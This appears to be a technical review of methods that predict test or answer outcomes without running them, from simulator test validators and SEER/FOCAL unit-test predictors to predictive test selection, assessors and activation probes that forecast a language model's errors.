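| Decision trees | 22% | 5% |
| Genetic programming, Tarantula | 11% | 7% |
| Decision rules | 11% | 3% |

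Although Ochiai led, decision rules generally gave more trustworthy verdicts. They had the highest relative accuracy at almost every threshold and raised the fewest false alarms, but they left most tests undecided. Tarantula's low accuracy is consistent with its bias towards narrow conditions. Ochiai was no longer significantly more accurate than Naish or decision trees at thresholds of 0.9 and above, perhaps because these thresholds remove the broad conditions that Ochiai favours.

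The most serious mistake is to predict a pass for a test that would fail, since nobody then runs the test. Overall, at thresholds below 0.9, Ochiai made this mistake least often or did not differ significantly from the other methods. At 0.9 and above, Tarantula made it least often, partly because it predicted results for so few tests. However, decision rules missed fewer failures than Ochiai on three of the eight subjects, including the autopilot.

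Jodat and colleagues describe the rate of missed failures at high thresholds as zero or negligible, below 3%. This is a share of all tests, both passing and failing. In a test set of 200, 3% is six tests. If the rules miss six failures, they miss 6% of the failures when 100 tests fail, but 30% when only 20 fail.

High accuracy calls for the same caution. For the requirement to avoid fixed objects, Ochiai's rules averaged 97% accuracy, although 70% of the training tests were flaky. Well-chosen rules could produce that score, but so could a single broad rule if nearly all the tests had the same result.

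### Training on verdicts that change

A team could remove flaky tests before training, but finding them takes many repeat runs. To see whether removing them was necessary, Jodat and colleagues made ten training sets for each flaky system, with the same inputs but verdicts from different runs. They learned rules from every set, repeating the learning 20 times to account for its randomness, and scored the rules on the same test set.

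With Ochiai, accuracy differed from its average by a mean of 4 percentage points, ranging from 0 on the single road to 10 on the requirement about other vehicles. The accuracy of decision rules differed by 3 points, but it averaged 11%, so the variation was proportionally much larger. Jodat and colleagues conclude that testers using Ochiai can leave flaky tests in the training data.

That conclusion is reasonable for a team that cares about the total number of right verdicts, but a team that will act on individual verdicts needs to know more, because two equally accurate sets of rules can disagree. If each is right on 60% of tests, they might both be right on as few as 20%. So even if accuracy stays the same after retraining, the verdict on a particular test may change.

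The rules may be robust to changing verdicts partly because they are simple. The conditions from genetic programming contained about two comparisons on average. A condition that short cannot easily fit one odd result, so a few reversed verdicts may barely change which conditions score well. A large neural network trained on single replies could be less robust, because it can memorise individual verdicts.

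### What the test sets leave out

The test sets contained few flaky tests. Jodat and colleagues kept only tests with ten identical verdicts when fewer than half of a system's tests were flaky. When more than half were flaky, they kept tests with at least eight matching verdicts out of ten and used the majority verdict as the correct answer.

This was reasonable, because a test that passes five times and fails five times has no single right verdict. But a predictor in use would be given such tests, and they are the hardest to forecast. Suppose a set of rules is right on 90% of the stable tests it decides and on half of the flaky ones. If a third of the tests it decides are flaky, as a third were for Dave2, its relative accuracy drops to about 77%.

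The looser standard for the flakiest systems also admits some tests by chance. A test with an even chance of passing gives at least eight matching verdicts out of ten about 11% of the time. Its majority verdict is then due to chance, but a predictor still gets credit for matching it. Predicting each test's failure probability and comparing it with the share of runs that failed would avoid both problems.

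The test inputs also resembled the training inputs. The same generator produced both, using the same ranges and the same limits on what was realistic. Jodat and colleagues spread the training inputs more evenly, but neither set came from recorded flights, journeys or network traffic. The results show that 100 or 200 examples can be enough to predict many verdicts for new inputs of the same kind, but the experiments did not test predictions for other kinds of input.

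The same controller drove in the town and on the single road, and Jodat and colleagues learned separate rules for each. A harder test would be to apply the lane-keeping rules from the single road to the town, which would show how much those rules depend on the controller and how much on the road. Prompts would be harder still, because the driving and autopilot systems have seven or eight input variables with known ranges, while a prompt can be any text, and nobody can spread training examples evenly over everything a user might ask.

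### From oracles to validators

Some of the fail rules for the autopilot exposed a missing assumption about the inputs. The autopilot has to bring the aircraft to a set altitude within 500 seconds. One rule predicts failure if the nose never points above level during that time and the thrust stays below 30% of its maximum for the first 250 seconds. This failure is unsurprising, because an aircraft needs thrust to climb. The requirement should have specified enough power, so the failure is little evidence of a fault in the autopilot's software.

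Some passes are equally uninformative. If the autopilot is off, the aircraft cannot break a requirement that applies only when the autopilot is on. A collision test with no objects near the car is also bound to pass. Counting such tests would make a system seem more reliable than it is.

In December 2025 Jodat and colleagues revised their paper and replaced "Test Oracles" in the title with "Test Validators". They now present the rules as a filter that removes uninformative inputs before anyone runs them. These inputs break a requirement's preconditions, exceed the conditions the system was designed for, or pose so little risk that the system is almost certain to pass. In a University of Ottawa thesis, Jodat (2026) lists the difficulty of generating valid and realistic inputs as a main problem of simulator testing, alongside cost and flakiness.

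In the revision, the rules still predict pass or fail, but they serve as a validator instead of an oracle. A confident "fail" now means that the tester should set the input aside, rather than that the system has behaved incorrectly. The tests most likely to exercise the system are now the inconclusive ones, and the tester still has to run them.

This concession means that the rules are most reliable where the answer is obvious to someone who knows the system, and that their high relative accuracy is little evidence that they can forecast surprising failures. It also explains how the predictor can do so well with so few examples, since broad conditions such as low thrust or very slow driving are easy to learn.

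Jodat and colleagues tested the new interpretation on 160 rules with a confidence of at least 0.9. GPT-5 found the most relevant sentences in technical standards, handbooks and earlier studies, and two graduate students judged whether each rule agreed with them. 80% of the rules matched the documents, another 8.7% partly matched, and none contradicted them. The documents did not cover the remaining 11.2%, but the students considered these rules plausible examples of safe driving or of conditions beyond the system's limits.

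This is good evidence that the rules make sense, but weaker evidence for their exact numbers. One router rule predicts poor quality when three high-priority classes of traffic together exceed 372 megabits per second. The matching documentation states only that the router limits high-priority traffic to its share of the bandwidth. Jodat and colleagues count this precision as an advantage, because engineers often have to guess such limits. But the 372 figure comes from a small sample of simulated traffic, so an engineer should check it with new simulations above and below that value before relying on it.

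Filtering out tests predicted to be safe can hide faults introduced by a software update. One rule predicts that a car starting in the centre of its lane at less than 6 km/h will stay there if the road is nearly straight. If an update to the controller introduced a fault at low speed, the filter would skip the tests that could reveal it. Jodat and colleagues leave updating the rules for new software versions to future work. Until then, a team can run a random sample of the tests that the filter would discard.

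The narrower claim is less useful to someone running a chatbot. A tester may discard an input the system was never meant to handle, but users will send such prompts anyway, and the replies can do harm even if the designers didn't expect the request. The operator can refuse requests outside the service's purpose, and simple rules may identify many of them. That leaves the ordinary-looking prompts that sometimes produce a bad reply, which correspond to the tests the validators leave inconclusive.

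### Warnings while a car is driving

Jodat and colleagues suggest that their rules could also work as monitors in a moving car. They found, for example, that Dave2 fails to keep its lane when the road turns by more than 15 degrees, so a monitor could alert the driver to take over at such a bend.

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020) had already tried to predict a driving network's failures from its camera images in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. Their monitor, SelfOracle, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. After training on images from normal driving, the autoencoder rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. SelfOracle raises an alarm when the error is large, which suggests that the driving network is in conditions it has not learned to handle.

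In a driving simulator, SelfOracle predicted 77% of misbehaviours, up to six seconds in advance. Unlike the rules of Jodat and colleagues, it needs no examples of failures for training. But it detects unfamiliar images, which only suggest that a failure may be near. Stocco and colleagues tested it by introducing unusual driving conditions, so the failures came with images that looked different from the training data. The monitor would find it much harder to detect bad steering on an ordinary-looking road, and it would raise false alarms when the network drove well in unfamiliar weather.

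Other researchers later used autoencoders before testing, to discard artificial test images that looked too unlike a network's training data. Stocco and others also built ThirdEye (2022), which checks for signs of trouble in attention maps, images that show which parts of the scene most influenced the driving network. Because these maps depend on the network as well as the camera image, ThirdEye can give different warnings for two networks on the same road.

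## Predicting unit-test results from code

Jodat and colleagues' simulator rules apply only to the system whose past tests produced them. A predictor that also takes the program's code as input could in principle predict results for a program nobody has run, because the code determines what the program does. Researchers have tried this with unit tests, which check one small part of a program, usually a single method (a named block of code).

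A unit test sets up inputs, calls the method and ends with an assertion that compares the output with the expected one. The code before the assertion, called the test prefix, runs the method but doesn't check the output. Two predictors, SEER and FOCAL, use the prefix and the method's code to predict whether the test will pass, without running any code.

### How SEER compares a test with a method

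*Perfect Is the Enemy of Test Oracle* (Ibrahimzada, Tekinoglu and colleagues, 2022) introduces SEER using an example function that should compute |x| × (x + 2) × (x − 2). In the faulty version, a misplaced parenthesis puts the whole product inside the absolute value. Both versions return 15 for x = 3. For x = 1, the correct version returns −3 and the faulty one returns 3, so a test with that input should fail on the faulty version.

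SEER uses a neural network to turn each test and each method into a vector, a list of numbers that represents a point in space. The training examples for this stage are triples: a test t, a version of the method that passes it (m+) and a version that fails it (m−). In essence, the loss for each triple is

loss = max(d(t, m+) − d(t, m−) + α, 0)

where d is the distance between two vectors and α is a fixed margin. The loss is zero once the passing version is closer to the test than the failing version by at least α. In a further stage, SEER joins the two vectors and trains a classifier to output "pass" or "fail".

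The prefix does not contain the expected answer. A call with x = 1 does not show whether −3 or 3 is right, and both versions are reasonable functions. The classifier can only infer the programmer's intention from names, common patterns and similar code in its training data. The simulator rules did not have this problem because all the verdicts for a study subject came from one fixed requirement.

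### Failures made by mutation

Ibrahimzada and colleagues started with Defects4J, a collection of 835 real bugs from 17 Java projects. To get more failures, they used mutation, which makes small automatic changes to working code, often several in the same method. They also generated extra tests automatically. The resulting 101,613 pairs of test and method break down as follows:

| Source of the method's code | Passing pairs | Failing pairs |
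|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 25,558 | 9,316 |
| Mutation | 7,827 | 58,912 |

Only 439 of the failing pairs combine a real bug with a test written by a developer. A rule that flagged every mutated method would be right on 83% of all pairs, so a classifier could be right on most pairs by learning to recognize mutated code. SEER's accuracy was 93%. It gave the right verdict for 95% of the mutants but only 80% of the real bugs. Ibrahimzada and colleagues attribute the gap to the small set of mutation operators, which produce more uniform faults than programmers do.

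They then trained SEER on the five largest projects and tested it on the others, reporting 77% precision and 82% recall with "pass" as the class to detect. Passing pairs outnumbered failing ones by 3.5 to 1, so a model that always answered "pass" would have had 78% precision and 100% recall.

*Insight Into SEER* (Lekan and Choquette, 2023) repeated this evaluation and calculated the score for failures, which the original paper had left out. SEER caught 14.1% of the failing tests. It also flagged about 18% of the passing tests, so a flagged test was slightly less likely to fail than an unflagged one.

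### FOCAL's two encoders and two losses

Zhao and colleagues designed FOCAL to catch more failures. It is based on CodeT5, a language model pretrained on code. Two encoders with the same weights process the test prefix and the method separately, and FOCAL averages each encoder's output into one vector. The classifier receives both vectors, their absolute difference and their element-by-element product. The difference and product help the classifier learn how the test and the method relate.

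Training minimises the equally weighted sum of a focal loss and a ranking loss, which Zhao and colleagues chose to make FOCAL more sensitive to failures. The focal loss gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets right with confidence. In its usual version, an example keeps 1% of its ordinary loss if the classifier gives the right verdict a probability of 0.9, and 81% if the probability is 0.1. The ranking loss, like SEER's, trains the model to give matching pairs of test and method a higher similarity score than mismatched pairs. Training changes only the classifier and a small set of added weights, leaving the CodeT5 weights fixed.

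The training data also came from Defects4J but was much larger, with about 1.8 million pairs, of which 68.9% fail. Zhao and colleagues deliberately included far more failures than a real project would have. They put all pairs derived from the same test and method in the same set, so that near-copies could not appear in both the training and test sets.

FOCAL correctly predicted the results of 97.65% of held-out pairs from the same 17 projects and identified 95.7% of the failing ones. The reported scores are consistent with a test set split evenly between passes and failures, although the stated share of failures is 68.9%. At that share, accuracy would still be about 97%.

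These scores are hard to interpret because of how Zhao and colleagues made the pairs. Passing pairs contain the original method, and failing pairs contain a mutated version of it. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising mutated code, without working out what the test does.

### Higher accuracy, fewer failures caught

Zhao and colleagues' test of SEER, in which it caught only 2.95% of the failures, used 229,401 pairs from 25 projects outside the training data, of which 9.1% fail. They gave FOCAL the same pairs, and the reported scores imply roughly these counts:

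| Predictor | Pairs flagged | Failures caught | Failures caught by flagging as many at random | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "pass" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |
| SEER | 10,900 | 614 | 990 | 86.7% |
| FOCAL | 30,200 | 4,856 | 2,740 | 82.0% |

Ranking the predictors by accuracy puts them in the wrong order for finding bugs. FOCAL caught 23.3% of the failures, nearly eight times as many as SEER, which did worse than random flagging. But FOCAL had the lowest accuracy because it also raised about 25,000 false alarms, or about five for every real failure it caught (16% precision).

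FOCAL did only a little better than chance. A team that ran only the tests it flagged would run 13% of all tests and find 23% of the failures. Zhao and colleagues consider this too low for dependable use. The simulator rules can return an inconclusive verdict, but neither predictor can, so both must predict a pass or a fail even for code unlike anything in their training data.

Lekan and Choquette had already tested SEER on 169,099 tests from 25 Java projects, where it caught 7.0% of the failures. Its accuracy was 89.2%, compared with 91.1% for always answering "pass". About 20% of the tests it flagged did fail, roughly twice the base rate, so its warnings were better than chance in this evaluation but not in the other. In both, it missed more than nine failures in ten.

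In one experiment, Lekan and Choquette added a comment about an exception to the end of every method and test. Comments don't change what a program does, but the share of failing tests that SEER caught dropped from 7.0% to about 1.4%. Its accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points because it also raised fewer false alarms. SEER had no comments in its training data, and the classifier probably treated the added words as code.

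SEER also has a fixed vocabulary, and 35% of the words and symbols in the new projects were missing from it. FOCAL may have done better partly because CodeT5 can split an unfamiliar name into known pieces. But when Lekan and Choquette looked only at the 2,643 tests with less than 15% of their words and symbols missing from the vocabulary, SEER's results did not improve. Zhao and colleagues changed the encoder, the losses and the training data at once, so their comparison cannot show which change helped.

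### Two shifts at once

The failures in the unseen projects differ in kind from those in training. Lekan and Choquette made their failing tests from passing tests that a program had generated from working code, and Zhao and colleagues used a similar method. Some of the generated tests check that a method throws an exception, an error signal, when it receives bad input. A catch block intercepts the exception, so the test passes. Deleting the block lets the exception escape, and the test fails.

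In these failing pairs, the method is correct and the change is in the test. Recognising mutated methods doesn't help here, because the predictor must determine that a particular input makes correct code throw an exception. A high score would show that it can predict exceptions, which is useful, but not that it can find bugs.

FOCAL's fail recall dropped from 95.7% to 23.3% when both the projects and the kind of failure changed, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Mutating methods in the 25 new projects would help to separate the two effects. SEER's original test on unseen projects already provides some evidence. The failures still came from real bugs and mutations, but SEER's fail recall was 14.1%, compared with 93% on familiar projects. New projects alone may therefore be enough to make such a predictor fail, although the mix of real bugs and mutations also changed.

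Both shifts matter for language models. A classifier trained on failures that researchers provoked on purpose may learn to detect signs of the provocation, which ordinary users' prompts will not contain.

### What the highlighted statements explain

When FOCAL predicts a failure, it also highlights the statements in the test and the method that contributed most to the prediction. It finds these statements with Integrated Gradients, which moves from a blank input to the real one in small steps and adds up each token's effect on the "fail" score. FOCAL then totals the effects for each statement.

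Zhao and colleagues checked the highlights on 300 pairs that FOCAL had predicted would fail. Removing the top three statements changed the prediction to "pass" in 52% of cases, compared with 6% for three random statements. They also searched for a single edit that would reverse the prediction, either deleting a statement or replacing one in the method with a statement from the original code. Editing one of the top three worked in 85.7% of cases, compared with 10.3% for random statements.

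This is good evidence that the highlighted statements drive FOCAL's predictions, but not that the predictions are right or that the statements contain a fault. Most of the successful edits were deletions, and deleting a line seldom repairs a program. At the precision FOCAL achieved on unseen projects, 84% of its warnings would be false alarms. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested whether the highlights help developers.

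Lekan and Choquette found a more basic problem with SEER's explanations. The published code for highlighting suspicious statements required a list of differences between the correct and faulty methods, and a developer who had that list would already know where the bug was.

### Large models as judges of code

Newer studies use general-purpose language models and usually give them the complete tests, including the assertions. The assertions specify the correct output, and the model has to work out whether the code produces it. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), models judged whether a proposed code change, or patch, would pass its tests. With a single call and no tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 80% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 86%. Some errors came from assuming what a function did instead of tracing it. As with SEER, accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the failing patches the models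 identified.

*Agentic Interpretation* (2026) gives an agent the whole repository, the patch and the tests, but does not let it run anything. It uses repositories newer than the models, because a model that had seen the real fix during training might recognise the answer instead of working it out. The aim is to save computation when a training process must judge around 100,000 patches. This works only if the agent, which may take up to 60 turns to reach a verdict, uses less computation than running the tests would.

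### Choosing which tests to run

Companies have had more success with the narrower problem of predicting which existing tests a new code change will break. Facebook's 2018 engineering post *Predictive test selection* describes a system that had already been in use for more than a year. Previously, Facebook ran every test that depended directly or indirectly on a changed file. For its mobile apps, that could be a quarter of all tests for each change.

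Facebook's system uses decision trees, trained on past code changes and their test results, to estimate the probability that each test that depends on the changed code will fail. It then runs the tests most likely to fail. Facebook reported that it ran a third of the dependent tests, doubled the efficiency of its testing infrastructure and still caught over 99.9% of faulty changes before they reached other engineers. The system could miss up to 5% of individual test failures and still catch that share of faulty changes, because a faulty change often breaks several tests and one failure is enough to expose it.

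These numbers are far better than FOCAL's, but the task is easier. The system has a long record of the same tests on the same codebase, and Facebook regularly retrains it on new results. A false alarm leads to only one unnecessary test run. Facebook can still catch a missed failure, because it tests the code exhaustively before releasing it. Engineers also rerun failed tests when they collect training data, so that the system doesn't learn to predict flaky failures.

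Google later built a similar system for code that engineers have already merged. In *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction*, Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues (2025) evaluated it on three months of data containing 120 billion possible test results. Only 7.7 million of these, about one in 16,000, were breakages. Google ranks the tests by risk and runs the riskiest ones.

Running the top 25% found 85% of the faulty changes, while a random 25% found 56%. The median time to detect a breakage fell from 107 minutes to 37. Google still runs the full test cycles, which find the other 15% of faulty changes later.

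Kondareddy and colleagues found that three weeks of training data worked better than a shorter or longer period. Older breakages had become less relevant, even within one company's codebase. They trained on earlier weeks and tested on later ones, because mixing the weeks at random would have leaked information about the future and inflated the results. They waited a week before labelling each result, since some flaky failures become apparent only when the test runs again much later.

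An operator could do the same with a language model, using forecasts of failure to decide which replies to check first rather than which prompts to block.

Models that rely on past failures are at a disadvantage when a team has few of them. In *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data*, Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues (2026) studied large projects at BMW, Teamscale and GitLab, where 39% of the failing tests had no earlier recorded failure. Instead of past failures, they trained a model on records of which tests and code developers had edited together, assuming that such tests are relevant to that code.

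The scores below measure how early failing tests come in the predicted order. A random order scores about 0.5, and a score near 1 means almost all the failures come first.

| Training method | BMW | Teamscale | GitLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past failures | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Past failures, without failure rates as an input | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Tests and code edited together | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

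The failure-trained model lost much of its lead at Teamscale and GitLab when it could no longer use each test's failure rate. Its lead had come partly from tests that fail repeatedly, which are easy to predict but may reveal nothing new. In the 25 GitLab cases where the alternative model did worse than a random order, the failures already existed in the main codebase and were unrelated to the change under test.

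## Predicting wrong answers before a language model writes them

Facebook and Google trained their predictors on long records of the same tests. Public benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, provide similar records for language models, because researchers have published which questions each model got right. A predictor can learn from these results using either the text of a question or the activations that the question produces inside the model.

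### Assessors, which use only the question

An assessor is a separate model that predicts whether a particular language model will answer a question correctly. To build one, a researcher runs the language model on a few thousand questions and marks each answer right or wrong. A program converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for questions with similar content. A simple classifier then learns which embeddings go with right answers. For a new question, the classifier estimates the probability of a right answer without running the language model. Since the marks reflect one model's strengths and weaknesses, each model usually needs its own assessor.

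*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) compared 492 pairings of a language model with an assessor, built from 41 language models, four kinds of embedding and three classifiers. The assessors were trained on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and engineering, and tested on other questions from the same set.

Their main score depends on both the model's accuracy and the quality of the forecasts. The operator chooses a tolerable error rate, say 10%, and ranks the questions by predicted chance of success. The operator then accepts as many questions as possible from the top of the ranking while keeping the error rate among them within the limit. The score is the share of questions accepted, which is the coverage at a fixed selective risk if only "pass" verdicts count as decisions. A model that is always wrong is perfectly predictable,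 but it scores zero because the operator can't accept any of its answers.

The table gives the share of questions an operator could accept with each of three assessors. It assumes a model that is right 75% of the time, like the best one in PredictaBoard. For the assessor with an AUROC of 0.7, the calculation also assumes that its scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

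| Tolerated error rate | Perfect assessor | AUROC of 0.7 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 82% | 0% |
| 10% | 83% | 24% | 0% |
| 5% | 79% | 3% | 0% |

The best assessors in PredictaBoard reached an AUROC of about 0.7, and most were close to guessing. Pacchiardi and colleagues also saw the steep drop shown in the table. The best pairs of model and assessor accepted a good share of questions when the error limit was 20%, far fewer at 10% and 5%, and almost none at stricter limits.

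They then tested the same assessors on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 reasoning questions. The accepted shares were lower, and the best pairs were not those that had done best on MMLU-Pro. A team that chooses an assessor by its score on familiar questions may therefore choose the wrong one for new questions.

The assessor most underestimated one version of GPT-4o on very long questions, many of them about law or engineering. It gave the model a 35% chance of correctly answering one about a shop owner who carried cash from Detroit into Canada without reporting it, and the model got it right. It most overestimated the model on short questions, many of which looked easy. An operator using this assessor would send long legal questions for review and miss failures on questions that look simple.

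People also find such failures hard to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an online forecasting game by Nicholas Carlini, in which players did only slightly better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would answer correctly.

### Rating what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replaced the embedding with ratings that people can interpret. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model follows written instructions to rate every question on each scale, from 0 to "5 or above". For example, a classic puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away. It might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures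 how hard the answer is to guess.

The ratings can be used to explain a forecast as well as to produce one. If a model's ability on four scales is 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the question demands a 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. For the actual forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, for each of 15 language models, using data from 16,108 questions in 20 benchmarks.

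On new questions from familiar tasks, the average AUROC, weighted toward the more accurate models, was 0.84. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did equally well. But fine-tuning it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each language model, while the random forest trained in four seconds on a laptop.

The demand ratings helped more when the questions were less familiar. When whole tasks were left out of training, the random forest scored 0.81, the fine-tuned Llama 0.79 and an assessor based on simple word embeddings 0.74. When whole benchmarks were left out, the random forest dropped to 0.75 and the other two fell much further. The random forest's probabilities remained fairly accurate. Its predicted success rates differed from the actual rates by about 4 percentage points on average, up from 1 on familiar tasks.

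These scores look much better than PredictaBoard's, but the tests differ. Zhou and colleagues pooled questions from 63 tasks, some far easier than others, so an assessor can score well just by telling easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose half the questions come from a benchmark where the model is right 90% of the time and half from one where it is right 30% of the time. An assessor that simply forecast each benchmark's average accuracy for all its questions would have an AUROC of 0.81. Such an assessor could help someone choose which tasks to give a model, but it couldn't pick out the wrong answers within a single task.

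The ratings also take computation, since a language model has to rate each question on 18 scales. For a short question, this could take more computation than answering it, so the method makes more sense when the task is long or a mistake would have serious consequences.

When whole benchmarks were left out, AUROC dropped by 0.05 to 0.11 for models trained to reason at length and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues think that their benchmarks contain too few questions that the strongest models get wrong, and that the training data covers too few combinations of demands.

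### Finding a direction for correct answers

An assessor has to use a model's past results to infer whether it can answer a question, whereas a probe can use the activations that the question produces in the model. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tried this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), training models to estimate their chance of answering a question correctly without seeing a proposed answer. The estimates were reasonably good on familiar kinds of question and worse on new ones. The models were proprietary and they never released the code, so other researchers couldn't easily repeat the work.

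In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: two Llama models, two models from Mistral, Qwen 2.5 7B, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The researchers recorded each model's activations at the last token of each question. The model then answered at temperature 0, and they marked the answer right or wrong.

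Their probe is one of the simplest possible. Let μ_true be the average activation vector for questions the model got right and μ_false the average for those it got wrong. The direction from wrong to right is

w = μ_true − μ_false

and the score of a new question with activation vector h is

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The score is the distance from the midpoint to the new question, measured along the line that joins the averages. A positive score places the question on the "right" side.

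Suppose an activation vector had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0), the midpoint is (2, 1), and a question at (2.5, 4) scores 0.5. The 4 doesn't affect the score because the averages differ only in the first number. Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose the most informative layer of each model using 10,000 questions from the large trivia dataset TriviaQA. The early layers were poor predictors, and the scores stopped improving about halfway through the model. Finding the direction took only 160 questions for a robust result, and using 2,560 questions worked as well as using more than 48,000.

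### From trivia to cities, sums and word problems

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested whether the direction applied beyond trivia by using it on other kinds of question without retraining. They compared it with assessors trained on embeddings of the same trivia questions, and with the percentage confidence each model gave when asked. The table shows the direction's lead over the best of these alternatives, in hundredths of AUROC, with ranges across the six models.

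| Question | Probe's lead |
|---|---|
| Which country is this city in? | 5–18 |
| What year was this person born? | 10–22 |
| Which country won this Olympic event? | 4–15 |
| What is 5 plus 2? (and other sums) | 28–39 |

On trivia itself, an assessor was slightly better than the probe. The assessor had probably learned which topics each model was weak on, but this helped little with questions about birth years. The probe's advantage on new subjects suggests that the activations contain information about the model's knowledge that the wording of a question doesn't reveal.

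One possible explanation is that the direction reflects how much the model has learned about the person or thing named in the question. Questions about trivia, cities and birth years all depend on whether the model has learned a fact of this kind. Some of the models answered "I don't know" to some questions without being told they could, and these questions tended to score low on the probe.

The direction barely predicted success on GSM8K, a set of about 8,000 school word problems. A typical problem asks how many hair clips Natalia sold over two months if she sold half as many in the second month as in the first. The assessors and the models' stated confidence also predicted success poorly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the signal doesn't transfer to arithmetic reasoning. But it did transfer to simple sums, where its lead over the other methods was largest, so the difficulty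 is probably in combining several steps.

Probes did better when Lugoloobi and colleagues trained them on right and wrong answers to mathematics problems. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.77 on GSM8K, and one trained on the harder MATH problems had 0.72 on the same test. For a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained to reason, the probe trained on MATH scored 0.52 on GSM8K, about the same as guessing. So activations can contain a signal for mathematical success, but a probe may need training on similar problems to find it.

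A team can also ask the model for a forecast. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tried this with 1,140 Python programming tasks. Every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated how many it would solve, although the overestimate was smaller in newer Claude models. Lowering every forecast can correct a constant overestimate, but it doesn't improve the ranking of tasks, and the probe's advantage on factual questions was in ranking.

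### Hard for people, hard for the model

A probe that appears to predict a model's failures may have learned only which questions people find hard. Lugoloobi and colleagues could separate difficulty for people from difficulty for models using about 4,000 problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. Each problem has a difficulty rating calculated from students' results, and the researchers recorded how often each model solved it.

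They trained one set of probes to predict the human rating and another to predict the model's success rate. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual values, where 1 means the predicted order is exactly right. GPT-OSS-20B is an open OpenAI model with three levels of reasoning effort. The text baseline uses only the words in the problem and gives more weight to words that are rare in other problems.

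| Model | Human difficulty | Model's success rate | Success rate from text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The activations predicted human difficulty better than they predicted the model's own success. Even so, at every level of effort, the forecasts of the model's success identified its failures better than the students' ratings did. A teacher's sense of which problems are hard is therefore a poor substitute for the model's own results.

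GPT-OSS also wrote longer chains of reasoning for problems that students found hard, even when it solved them reliably. Length is therefore a poor sign of a wrong answer unless the operator accounts for how hard the problem is for students.

Part of the gap between the first two columns may come from measurement. The students' ratings are stable, but the researchers estimated GPT-OSS's success rate on each problem from only five answers. At high effort the model also solved most problems every time, so a probe had fewer real differences by which to rank them.

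### Sending each question to a suitable model

A forecast doesn't have to be right about every question to save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router for five options: two small models and GPT-OSS-20B at each level of effort. Each option has its own probe, and the router picks the one with the highest value of

predicted success − λ × cost

where the cost is on a scale from 0 to 1 and λ sets how much the operator cares about it. Suppose λ is 0.4, the small model costs 0.1 and the large one costs 1. If the forecasts for an easy question are 0.85 and 0.95, the small model wins by 0.81 to 0.55. If they are 0.2 and 0.9 for a hard question, the large model wins by 0.5 to 0.16.

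The results below are for the 5,000 test problems in MATH. Every option answered each problem five times, and the most common answer counted.

| Choice | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, low effort | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Router, set to match high effort | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router, ignoring cost | 93.1% | $26.18 |
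| Perfect knowledge of who will succeed | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The router matched the accuracy of the most expensive option for about 70% less. Most of that saving came from avoiding the high setting, which cost more than three times as much as medium effort and was 0.6 percentage points more accurate. Using medium effort for every question saved about as much. Compared with that, the router's forecasts added 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, or about 35 right answers in 5,000, for an extra 78 cents.

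The router gives better evidence that the probes work when it ignores cost, because it was then more accurate than any single option. It sent some problems that the strongest model could not solve to a model that could. The last row shows what better forecasts could achieve, at about half the cost of the router that matched high effort.

The table leaves out the cost of training the probes, which required answers from all five options on 7,500 problems. At the same prices, those answers cost about $116. The router saves about $27 per 5,000 problems compared with high effort, so it would recover that cost after roughly 21,000 problems. It saves nothing compared with medium effort and would never recover the cost.

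On GSM8K, one small model was as accurate as any other, and the router mostly learned to avoid expensive options. On the harder 2025 AIME, the router matched the best option's 93.3% accuracy and cost over a third less, but the test has only 30 problems.

### Why longer reasoning is harder to forecast

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, it got more answers right, but linear probes became worse at predicting which ones. Between low and high reasoning effort, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

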